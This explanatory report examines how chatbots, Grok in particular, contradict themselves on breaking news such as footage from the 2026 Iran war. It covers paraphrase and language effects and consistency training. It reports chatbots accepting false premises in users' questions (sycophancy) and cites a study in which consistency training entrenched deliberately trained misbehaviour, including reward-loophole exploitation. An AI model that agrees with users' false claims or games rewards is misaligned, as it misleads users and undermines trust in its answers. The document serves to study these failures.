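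Vasilyev also found three changes in the services during the month. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of the usual January. On those days, its comments were about 16% longer and it gave twice as many scores of zero to the presidential actions. On 28 September it gave both dates at different times of day, which suggests that two people could have reached different versions under the same name within hours of each other.

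Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September. To a user, the change would have looked at first like little more than a renamed option, but the model's confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale and its scores became milder. Scores from the same day also became more consistent, with the average difference between them falling from 0.66 to 0.46. An update can therefore change how much answers vary between runs, as well as the answers themselves.

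Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out. It scored 8% of the actions as zero at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with 0.2–2.5% on other days. The change was visible only because someone had been asking the same questions every day. The model's reported knowledge date and the length of its comments stayed the same, and Anthropic did not change its published instructions for the model. Vasilyev could not find the cause.

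### Questions with checkable answers

In repeated tests, chatbots answer factual questions fairly consistently, with exceptions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers in the UK. One criterion was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when they asked in different ways.

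Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in "a handful" of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. More often, they presented old figures or policies as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The repeats were a day apart, so a changed answer could come from random sampling, a different web page or an update to the chatbot. The questions also concerned standing rules and policies, which have official sources.

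Chatbots sometimes get even easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The remaining 7.6% could include questions it always got wrong as well as ones it got wrong only occasionally, so it doesn't measure how often the model's answers contradicted one another.

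### Grok in the 2026 Iran war

The best-documented contradictions about more recent breaking news again come from Grok. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a strike that day hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. At least 160 people died, most of them young children. X users asked Grok to identify a video of the aftermath.

Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, collected three incompatible answers that Grok gave about the same video on 1 March. Grok told some users that the video showed the aftermath of a 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and told others that it came from a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul. Later that day, it correctly told some users that the footage was recent and came from Minab. Nilo Tabrizy, an investigative reporter, matched the building in the video to a location there.

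When users accused Grok of lying, it replied that it was "just updating on verification". That could explain the switch to Minab, since news organisations were confirming the strike during the day. It explains the two false answers less well, because no new evidence about Peshawar in 2014 or Kabul in 2021 was coming out. Posts on X may have contributed to those answers. Some users were claiming at the time that the strike hadn't happened and that the footage was propaganda, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*.

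Grok also gave conflicting answers about other images from the war. ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, describes two cases in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*. In some replies, Grok said photographs of freshly dug graves for the victims in Minab were from Jakarta, Indonesia, while in others it gave a different explanation. An AI-generated video showed people pledging allegiance to a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei, the son of Iran's Supreme Leader. Grok sometimes identified it as fabricated and sometimes treated it as real. ASL19 also found that Grok's answers differed between languages.

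Sometimes both conflicting answers were wrong. On 8 March, an account on X shared a video of a large fire at Glasgow's Central Station and claimed it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. Grok first said the video showed a fire in Tel Aviv that fitted reports of missile debris from the current war, and later said it showed a residential fire there in 2024. Someone comparing the two replies could have concluded that only the date was in doubt.

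RTÉ also found a case in which Grok kept repeating a false answer. A real video taken after Israeli strikes on Tehran showed flames running along the drainage canals of a city street. Grok identified it as a 2017 wildfire in California and didn't change its answer when users sent it footage of the California fire for comparison. It repeated the error even after X's head of product told it to revise its answer in line with a community note. Community notes therefore don't always correct Grok as quickly as one did with the airport video.

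None of these reports gives a contradiction rate. The published examples number a few dozen at most, while mentions of Grok on X reached 1.8 million on the first day of the war, up from a daily average of 1.27 million, by RTÉ's count. Reporters also look for contradictions because they make a good story, so consistently correct answers are unlikely to be reported. The cases do show that the problem DFRLab found in June 2025 was still there more than eight months later, in another war with similar footage.

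### Two tests from the summer of 2026

The two largest tests of chatbots on viral false claims in the summer of 2026 were not designed to measure contradictions. Full Fact ran one of them over five months and published the results in August. Its journalists asked each question only once before publishing their fact check and once after, so a relevant new source had come out between the two answers.

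The journalists found 39 major errors. Most of the errors listed before the fact checks were published don't appear on the list made afterwards, which has only six entries. The fact checks may well have helped, but random variation between answers would produce some of the same improvement. If a chatbot answers every question falsely 40% of the time and never learns anything, it will still get 60% of the questions it first got wrong right on the second attempt, on average. To measure the effect of a fact check, the journalists would have needed several answers from before its publication and several from after.

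Random sampling is a less plausible explanation for the mistakes that persisted. Five of the six entries on the later list repeat an earlier error by the same model. For example, Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still misdated a video of a march in London. Some of these false answers probably had a high answer share, but two attempts are too few to say how high.

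NPR, the US public broadcaster, ran the other test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the false claim was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July, they entered all 30 questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

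The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. In describing its method, NPR doesn't mention repeating any question in the same wording, so it is impossible to tell whether the chatbots would fail on the other quarter every time or only sometimes. All six chatbots rejected the false premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed one of its own monasteries, but one answer from each can't show that any of them would do so every time.

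Nobody can fill this gap now. Once reporters contact a company about a wrong answer, the conditions that produced it may disappear. Google told NPR that some of the answers had changed by publication, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with the company.

An older investigation, Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), did repeat identical searches. It tested stills from misleading videos that the charity had already fact-checked. The AI summaries changed with each search, even for the same image. For two frames taken moments apart from one video-game clip, one summary described an air-defence system shooting down incoming projectiles and the other described a SpaceX rocket launch. The charity didn't count how often the summaries contradicted one another. Google blamed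 the errors on the visual search results that the summaries relied on.

### The study that is missing

No published study appears to have tested current chatbots by repeating an identical question while an event was still breaking. Each existing test lacks at least one part of that design.

| Test | Same wording repeated? | Repeats close together? | Breaking event? | 2026 chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
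| DFRLab | No, similar wording | Some within a minute | Yes | No |
| Makhortykh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vasilyev | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full Fact, daily questions | Yes | No, a day apart | No | Yes |
| Full Fact, before and after fact checks | Yes | No | Some recent claims | Some |
| NPR | No | No | Recent claims | Yes |

A reasonable guess from these results is that contradictions are rare when a chatbot has plenty of settled evidence and can become common when it has to judge footage whose origin hasn't been traced. But the high figure comes from Grok in 2025 with varied prompts, while the low figures come from other chatbots with identical prompts. The differences in chatbots and prompts must explain some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

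Suzgun and colleagues collected 12,600 answers in their BBC news test but asked each chatbot each question only once, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Repeating the questions a few minutes later would have shown how often each chatbot contradicted itself on same-day news. If 5% of the paired answers had conflicted, the margin of error for each chatbot would have been about one percentage point either way. But the questions came from published BBC articles, so repeating them would not have covered the period before any reliable report exists.

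For a single viral video, researchers would need to ask the same question many times. If a chatbot gave a particular answer 30% of the time, they could estimate that share to within about nine percentage points from 100 responses, and to within about three from 1,000. They would also have to start quickly. In DFRLab's case, Grok began citing the community note within about a minute of the note's first known appearance, and a researcher who started after that would have found Grok much more accurate.

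## How much does the answer change when the question is reworded?

People who ask a chatbot about the same video rarely type the same words. One might ask "is this real?", another "is this footage authentic?" and a third "how many people died in this strike?" The first two questions mean the same thing, so they should get the same answer. The third assumes that the strike happened. In tests, rewording a question without changing its meaning alters some answers that would stay the same if the original question were repeated, and including a false claim in the question alters far more.

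### How researchers measure paraphrase stability

Paraphrase stability is how consistent a chatbot's answer stays when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. To measure it, researchers write several versions of a question, check that they mean the same thing, and compare the meanings of the answers. They also need to ask each version more than once, because answers to two wordings can differ by chance.

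Suppose researchers compare 1,000 pairs of answers to differently worded versions of a question, and 120 pairs (12%) disagree. They also compare 1,000 pairs of answers to the same wording, and 80 pairs (8%) disagree. Rewording added 4 percentage points. The other 8 points of disagreement would have occurred without it, so reporting 12% as the effect of wording would overstate it threefold. The margin of error on the 4 points is about 2.6 points either way. With only 100 pairs of each kind, it would be about 8 points, too wide to show whether wording matters.

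An average of 4 points can hide large effects of particular wordings. If a question has two possible answers, and *p<sub>f</sub>* is the share of one of them under wording *f*, then

$$\text{paraphrase disagreement} - \text{rerun disagreement} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_f)$$

The same relation holds for wordings as for sets of retrieved pages. In the example, the variance is 0.02, so the standard deviation is 0.14. An answer's share therefore typically varies by about 14 percentage points across wordings.

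Checking that the wordings mean the same thing is the hard part. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write paraphrases and threw out any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. They then used the model to check whether each paraphrase was a request for the same information, and a second program to test whether each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. A few paraphrases probably still changed the meaning, which would make the tested models look slightly less stable than they are.

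### From ParaRel to current measurements

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced ParaRel, a dataset of factual queries that are each phrased in several ways. Language models of the time often answered the different phrasings inconsistently. Sclar and colleagues later found that formatting changes that didn't affect the meaning could move a model's test score by up to 76 percentage points. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues called for tests to use many prompts instead of one. The same year, Moore and colleagues found that answers to value-laden questions were fairly consistent across paraphrases and languages, though less so on controversial topics, according to Vasilyev.

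Some of the largest swings in scores came from how the answers were marked. Older tests often used a program that looked for the answer in a fixed form, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 sets of instructions. On one science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the 12 sets when answers had to match a fixed form. When a language model judged the answers by meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely a result of how the models are evaluated.

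That conclusion holds better for average scores than for individual questions. In the same study, people marked the answers to 300 questions by hand. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 sets of instructions changed whether the answer was right. The researchers varied the instructions around the question, such as how to format the answer, more than the question itself.

*Same Question, Different Answers* shows that rewording questions can change individual results without changing a model's average score much. It covers 13 models at temperature 0 on factual and mathematical questions. A model's average score usually moved by 5 points or less, but for up to 23% of questions, the most common result across the wordings differed from the result for the original wording. On a test of common misconceptions, one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had exactly the same accuracy whether scored on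 the original wording or on the most common result, yet 23% of its results changed between right, wrong and no answer.

In up to 47% of the sets of wordings, at least two results differed. This sounds worse than it is, because one odd answer makes a whole set inconsistent. If seven of eight wordings get one answer and the eighth gets another, only 7 of the set's 28 pairs of answers (25%) differ. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used a similar count for multiple-choice questions in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. Models chose the same option across all six wordings for about 70–85% of the questions.

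None of those figures is adjusted for the disagreement between reruns of the same wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares disagreement between wordings with disagreement between reruns. Four models answered about 400 questions from three tests, with seven wordings per question and five answers per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than answers to the same wording. On the misconceptions test, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it changed. The 10.6-point difference implies that the chance of answering a question correctly varied between its wordings with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points.

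The one exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right on its test, so its correctness had little room to vary. At temperature 0, correctness differed between reruns 0.2–4.9% of the time and between wordings up to 16.4% of the time, so wording still mattered with random sampling turned off.

Chatbots were less likely to get all five answers right when a question was worded five different ways than when one wording was repeated five times. The difference ranged from 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Tests that repeat one wording therefore overstate how consistent a chatbot will be for users who phrase the question themselves.

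Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably make a model more consistent across wordings. When Faghih and colleagues switched on reasoning in six Qwen-3 models, the share of grade-school mathematics problems the models solved under every wording rose from 71% to 78%. On a general-knowledge test, the share of questions they answered correctly under every wording fell from 52% to 41%, although overall accuracy fell by only 3 points.

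Rewording may matter less for open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased 30 such prompts, collected 20 answers per version from each of 42 models, and found that the answers stayed relatively consistent. But it measured how similar the answers were, which is a poor way to detect contradictions because sentences like "the video is genuine" and "the video is fake" are similar.

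These studies tested mostly older or smaller models on settled facts, without live web search. Current chatbots may well give steadier answers to the same questions. During a breaking event, rewording a question can also change what the chatbot searches for. No published study appears to have compared rewording a question with repeating it word for word while an event was unfolding.

### Questions that contain a claim

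"Why did Iran destroy this airport?" presupposes that Iran destroyed it, so it is not a paraphrase of "Did Iran destroy this airport?" If a chatbot gives reasons in answer to the first question but says no to the second, the problem is more that it accepted the user's claim than that it is sensitive to wording.

To measure how a claim built into a question affects the answer, researchers should compare the loaded question with a neutral paraphrase, since any edit to a question can change the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Compared to What?*, using 919 medical cases. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first rate alone would be misleading as evidence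 of gender bias.

False claims in a question have a much larger effect. Suzgun and colleagues took questions about real events from four days of BBC coverage of the US and Canada and altered one detail in each, such as who did something or when. They also added an option for "insufficient information". One article, for example, cited the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the figure "according to the Heritage Foundation", so a chatbot that answered 53% had missed the change of source.

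The four chatbots in this test scored 88–96% on the ordinary questions and 19–70% on the ones altered to include a false detail. The researchers also recorded how often each chatbot pointed out or corrected that detail.

| Chatbot | Right answer despite the false detail | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
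| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time and scored close to the 17% expected from blind guessing. Grok often reached the right answer without mentioning the error in the question, so its users could have kept their mistaken belief. Claude usually detected the error but often still chose a wrong option.

The drop from ordinary to altered questions was 26 points for Grok and 69 for GPT-5, a far larger effect than paraphrasing had in any of the studies above. The size of the drop partly reflects the test's design, since the researchers deliberately made the false details subtle. Each chatbot answered only 100 altered questions, all in English. Some of the errors were fairly harmless. A user told that the figure is 53%, for example, has the right number but the wrong source. All four models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date. But people often misremember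 details of the news, so a chatbot that passes a test with well-formed questions may do much worse with users' own questions.

Loaded questions can also make a chatbot's errors fall mostly on people who already believe the false claim. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a false report, and a quarter of them word the question as if the report were true. If the chatbot confirms the report in 5% of its answers to the neutral question and 40% of its answers to the loaded one, 1,375 people get a false answer. Of these, 1,000 (73%) already assumed the report was true. A researcher who tested only the neutral question would report an error rate of 5%, although nearly 14% of users got a false answer.

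The wording of a question can affect the answer even more when the question is about an image. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows based partly on the words in the question. Mahadevan recommends narrow requests, such as asking it to read any visible text or list the landmarks in the image. Asking "Is this real?" pushes it to guess beyond what the image shows. ASL19 also cites an audit of five language models by Factnameh and Gazzetta. The audit found that some models resisted the framing of a political question, while others adopted its vocabulary and its account of cause and effect.

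### The language of the question

Even when a translation preserves a question's meaning, it can change the answer more than a paraphrase does, because the chatbot may search in another language and read different pages.

In the BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues, accuracy was 79% for questions in Hindi and 89–91% for questions in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. They wrote fluent Hindi, but they often answered from English pages with different details, as in the question about Indian sailors. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet.

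Two other findings support this explanation. Chatbots from all four companies made similar wrong substitutions, which suggests a weakness in their search results. Web search also helped less in Hindi, where it raised GPT-5's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 31 points on the English questions.

The 10-point gap still doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the questions came from different articles in each language. The Hindi service publishes more local, transport and education news, which chatbots handle less well in any language. But Hindi still trailed the other languages on education questions alone. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely to appear, so a user in Delhi might get better answers.

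*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) used the same trivia questions in six languages and reports that, on average, models answered 52% of them correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. Some of that variation could be chance, so the figure needs to be compared with how often answers change when a question is repeated in the same language. A model that had a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, regardless of language, would give a mix of right and wrong answers to about 47% of the questions over six attempts. Real models are usually more consistent than that when asked the same question again, so language probably does matter, but the 52% doesn't show how much.

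The clearest example from a live event is a video that spread during the 2026 Iran war, showing a large number of missiles falling in a uniform pattern and hitting without a sound. When users asked about it in English, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a specific date, according to ASL19. When they asked in Arabic, Grok said it had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, because the video was AI-generated. Grok also contradicts itself within one language, so showing that language caused the difference would require asking repeatedly in both. If it did, English and Arabic speakers would tend to get different false accounts of the same video, and few would compare answers.

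### Training a model to give the same answer

Developers can train a model to answer more consistently by rewarding it when its answers to different wordings of the same question agree. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, describes one such method for models that read retrieved documents before they answer.

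Rewording a question can change the answer partly by changing which documents the chatbot retrieves. In one experiment, each wording of a question retrieved five documents from Wikipedia, and two wordings typically had only two or three in common. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a small Llama model gave answers with the same information for 78% of pairs of wordings. When every wording got the same documents, the figure rose to 89%, so about half of the inconsistency came from retrieval and the rest from the model's reaction to the wording. On five other sets of questions, retrieval accounted for between a quarter and two-fifths of the inconsistency.

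The training starts with six wordings of a question. The model generates four answers to each wording, and the software scores every answer by how many words it shares with answers to the other wordings. The software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For short factual questions, the researchers added a second reward for matching the correct answer.

With both rewards, consistency on TriviaQA rose from 78% to 91%, and the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 56% to 77%. For questions that need longer answers, the researchers rewarded agreement alone. On one set of these questions, consistency rose from 63% to 73% and accuracy from 74% to 78%. On another, consistency rose from 53% to 59% but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

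On harder questions, which required combining facts from several documents, the model still gave different answers when it retrieved different documents. On one set of these questions, consistency after training was 78% when each wording retrieved its own documents and 96% when all wordings shared them. Differences in retrieval accounted for about four-fifths of the remaining inconsistency. A question about a breaking event is probably closer to this case than to trivia, because the model can't rely on what it learned in training.

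The agreement reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Suppose a model gives the same false answer to a question 70% of the time and the true answer 30% of the time, however the question is worded. The false answer agrees with more of the other answers, so the training favours it. If the training succeeds completely, the chance that two users get contradictory answers falls from 42% to zero, but the share of users who get the false answer rises from 70% to 100%. If the false answer had started at 30%, the same training would have removed it. Rewarding correct answers would help, but developers can do that only when they already know the answer, which rules out events that haven't happened yet.

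A model could also earn the reward by being vague. If it answered every question with "This has not been verified," however the question was worded, it would be consistent but useless. Sometimes that answer is right, as it was when Grok consistently gave it about the claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent.

Consistency training can even strengthen a fault unrelated to random variation. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced some faults, such as exploiting loopholes to score highly on a task, but more often increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Depending on the method, only 12–42% of runs made the models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani argue that pressure for consistency tends to suppress erratic behaviour and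 reinforce behaviour that is already stable. Reliably agreeing with false claims in users' questions would be an example of stable behaviour.

Other researchers have had more success using consistency training against sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as the user's own opinion. In one version, the model answers a question without the cue, then learns to give the same answer when the cue is present. Africa and Mani included this method among their seven, so their different results may come from the models they started with, which already had the fault. If a chatbot correctly calls a video fake when one user asks neutrally, the training should help it give the same answer to another who insists the video is real. But the method copies the neutral answer even when it is wrong, and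 then both users will be misled.

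## Is the variation itself misinformation?

When two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. Most definitions of misinformation cover the false answer but not the difference between the two, because the difference is not itself a claim about the world. Variation can still do harm of its own, mainly by hiding errors from the people who receive them and by letting anyone repeat a question until the chatbot gives the answer they want. But a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer sometimes misleads more people than one whose answers vary, when that answer is false.

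### What the definitions cover

Researchers don't agree on a definition of misinformation. A review of health research found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms, according to the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025). Nearly all researchers count false information as misinformation. Many also count true information that misleads, and some exclude deliberate lies.

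Luciano Floridi's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines misinformation as false content and disinformation as false content whose source knows it is false. *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) also treats misinformation as inaccurate information, whether the cause is an honest mistake, negligence, bias or a lie. Fallis defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading people, either because someone intends it to mislead or because its source regularly benefits when it does.

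By these definitions, a chatbot's false answer is misinformation but usually not disinformation. Fallis's example of an honest mistake is "Dewey Defeats Truman", the *Chicago Tribune*'s headline after the 1948 US presidential election, which Truman had won. Similarly, nobody intends to mislead when random sampling produces a false answer. The chatbot's company may benefit from the randomness, since *Stochastic lies* suggests that predictable answers would be less engaging. But it would benefit from the variety, not from people believing something false, so misleading people isn't the function of the answers.

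Differences in wording add no misinformation, because the two versions are either both true or both false. Differences in emphasis are harder to judge, because an answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. Fallis describes how pursuers who didn't recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where Athanasius was, and he replied, "Not far away." A chatbot that leaves out a port's poor safety record may also mislead its reader, but by accident. Floridi's definition wouldn't count that answer as misinformation, but a definition that includes misleading truths might.

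Some conflicting answers fall outside Floridi's definition of misinformation because they are instructions, which he treats as a kind of information that can't be true or false. After a chemical leak, a chatbot might advise one user to stay indoors and another to leave the area. Neither instruction is misinformation under this definition, though following the wrong one could be fatal.

When two answers contradict each other about facts, the falsehood is in one or both of the answers. Fallis uses "information" for something that represents part of the world as being a certain way. "The airport is destroyed" and "the airport is intact" both do that, but the fact that a chatbot gave both answers doesn't represent the airport as being any particular way. That fact is still evidence, as a footprint is for a detective. Someone who sees both answers can correctly conclude that the chatbot is unreliable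 on this question.

A possible way around this problem is to judge all of a chatbot's answers about an event together. The National Academies leave open whether researchers should assess misinformation claim by claim or by the narrative that repeated claims build up. Assessing the narrative would work for a chatbot that keeps repeating one falsehood, but not for one that calls a video fake 69% of the time and real 31% of the time, because those answers don't form a narrative.

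### When the evidence is still changing

The National Academies' definition of misinformation covers claims that are "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time", so it depends on the evidence, not on whether a claim is true. The committee wrote it for science, but the evidence also changes in breaking news, usually over hours instead of years. If officials have confirmed four deaths by nine in the morning, an answer of four fits the evidence, even if they later learn that eleven people had already died.

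This evidence-based definition gives odd results when answers contradict each other. If the evidence about a video is evenly split, an unqualified "real" and an unqualified "fake" both go beyond it, so both could count as misinformation even though one is true. If all the early evidence supports a false claim, an answer that repeats the claim wouldn't count as misinformation, but a true answer that contradicts it would. A contradiction means at least one answer is false, but under this definition it doesn't establish which answers are misinformation, or how many.

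*Knowledge and disinformation* comes closer to covering variation by defining disinformation as content that tends to generate ignorance under normal conditions, whether or not the content is false. Someone could argue that a chatbot whose answers are false 31% of the time leaves even the users who get true answers ignorant. Their beliefs are true only by luck, and philosophers generally don't count a lucky guess as knowledge.

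Without a threshold for how often a source can be wrong, that argument would apply to every source, since all of them are wrong sometimes. Yet people still learn things from a newspaper that is right 99% of the time. The definition also applies to a unit of content, which here means one answer. At most, then, it would classify some true answers as disinformation along with the false ones, but not the variation among answers.

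### Careless speech

The concept that best fits variation is careless speech, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) introduce in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* and distinguish from misinformation. Careless speech is text that a model generates in response to a factual question, that readers would reasonably take as fact, and that has at least one of several faults, such as factual errors, missing context, missing sources, or no sign of uncertainty where one is needed. For example, they say a sign of uncertainty is needed when a model's responses vary substantially over time.

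If a chatbot calls a video fake 69% of the time and real 31% of the time, without warning that it is unsure, both verdicts are careless speech, including the true one. The problem is the missing warning, so a chatbot whose answers varied just as much would avoid this particular fault by saying it wasn't sure.

Missing context would also cover many differences in emphasis, which makes the category very broad. In *Fact-check?*, only 30% of Grok's answers to verification requests linked to or named a source. Another 60% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 10% gave a verdict with no evidence. If leaving out sources is enough to make an answer careless speech, most of these answers might qualify, whether or not they were right. That may be a fair criticism of the product, but it doesn't help identify who ended up with a false belief.

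Wachter and colleagues also warn that chatbots will repeat majority views far more often than minority ones, until accounts of history and science become more uniform than the evidence justifies. Some variation between answers might slow this down, but random contradictions about whether a building is on fire probably wouldn't help much, because they don't represent different schools of thought.

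### The case that variation does further harm

Even if variation isn't misinformation, it might make misinformation worse, partly because chance decides who gets the false answer. Two neighbours can ask the same question in the same minute, and only one gets the true answer. *Stochastic lies* describes this as unequal exposure to information.

The inequality is real, but it is milder than some others because both neighbours faced the same 31% risk of a false answer before they asked. A chatbot that consistently does worse in Hindi puts the same people at a disadvantage every time, which is arguably less fair than giving false answers at random.

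A more serious problem is that a user can't detect the variation from one answer. If 31% of answers are false, a second answer will contradict the first 43% of the time, and five attempts will produce both true and false answers 84% of the time. Few people seem to ask again. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the users in their data had prompted Grok only once. Their data were a sample of Grok's replies, so some of those users must have sent other prompts that the sample missed. But many of the users who prompted Grok more than once were probably asking about different things.

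The same difficulty affects people who check chatbots for errors. Everyone who bought that edition of the *Chicago Tribune* saw the same headline, so any reader who knew the election result could point out the mistake. By contrast, a journalist who asks the chatbot about the video only once has a 69% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Correction is also harder, because there is no single false statement to correct. When X displays a community note under a false post, everyone who opens the post afterwards can see the note. Grok's false answers are spread over many separate replies, and notes hardly ever appear on replies. *Fact-check?* found that of the 5,384 replies users had asked Grok about, only one displayed a note.

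Notes on the original post help, but they come late. In the same study, Grok typically answered within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. If Grok wrongly calls a genuine video fake, X won't display a note confirming that the video is real, because it displays only notes that label a post as misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes in support of posts that users had questioned, and X displayed none of them.

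Fallis argues that an honest mistake can become disinformation if the source sees that people have the wrong idea and passes up a chance to correct it, because their error is then no longer an accident. A newspaper can print a correction for all its readers, but a chatbot company would have to find the users who received the false version or warn everyone who asked. The company also has to know about the error first, and an employee who tries to reproduce a complaint may well get the true answer.

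### Asking until the answer comes out right

Variation also gives people a way to manufacture evidence. If a chatbot gives a particular answer with probability *q*, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

because (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that every attempt fails. With a false answer that comes up 4% of the time, someone who asks 50 times has an 87% chance of getting it. Seventeen attempts are enough for an even chance. A chatbot that is right 96% of the time can therefore supply almost any patient person with a screenshot of it being wrong.

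Such a screenshot is a genuine record of what the chatbot wrote. Fallis discusses a similar case, a television commercial in which Black Flag Roach Killer beat a rival brand. The demonstration used roaches from a strain resistant to the rival's type of poison, so it misled viewers without showing anything false. The screenshot misleads in the same way by leaving out the attempts that produced a different answer. Once someone selects it to deceive others, its function is to mislead, and an accidental error has become disinformation.

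Something similar can happen even if nobody deliberately reruns the question. Suppose 10,000 people each ask once, and 400 of them get the false answer. If 20% of those 400 share a screenshot because the answer is surprising, and 2% of the other 9,600 share theirs, then 80 false screenshots and 192 true ones will circulate. About 29% of the shared screenshots would show the false answer, even though the chatbot gave it only 4% of the time.

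It isn't clear how often people rerun questions for this purpose, but they do use Grok's verdicts in arguments. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) collected 50 replies in which people used Grok to correct false claims. Bobek and colleagues classed 18.6% of prompts from repeat users as debate, compared with 10.3% of those from one-time users. Some repeat users could have kept asking in order to win an argument, or they could have been arguing about several things.

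Someone who wants a misleading screenshot can also fake one. IBTimes UK's *'Even Grok' Trend Floods X as Users Worldwide Share Viral Jokes* reports that some people share invented conversations with the chatbot to provoke a reaction. This limits how much harm reruns can add, but variation also makes fakes harder to expose. If a chatbot always gave the same answer, anyone could check a screenshot by asking the same question, but when answers vary, failing to reproduce it proves little. If a chatbot really gives an answer 4% of the time, someone who asks 20 times still has a 44% chance of never seeing it.

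### The case that it doesn't

Most people see one answer, and a false answer misleads its reader just as much whether or not other users got the same one. Even Grok's public replies had a median of only 44 views in the data from Bobek and colleagues. On this view, the harm of 3,100 false answers is the sum of the harm each one does, and listing the variation as a further harm would count the same damage twice.

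That is a good reply to the complaint about chance, but a weaker one to the complaints about detection, correction and selective sharing, because those concern what happens after someone gets the answer. The duration of a false belief depends partly on whether anyone notices the error, and a screenshot chosen for sharing can reach people who never asked the chatbot anything.

Disagreement is also normal among human sources. News outlets often report different death tolls on the first day of a disaster. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts for a study by Renault and colleagues, and according to *Fact-check?* they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. Anyone who condemns a chatbot just because two of its answers conflict would have to make a similar criticism of professional fact-checking.

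But disagreement between two fact-checkers is more like disagreement between two chatbots than like one chatbot contradicting itself. A reader can learn that one newspaper is careless and switch to another. When Grok gives two contradictory answers, both come from the same source in the same confident style, so a reader can't use reputation to choose between them.

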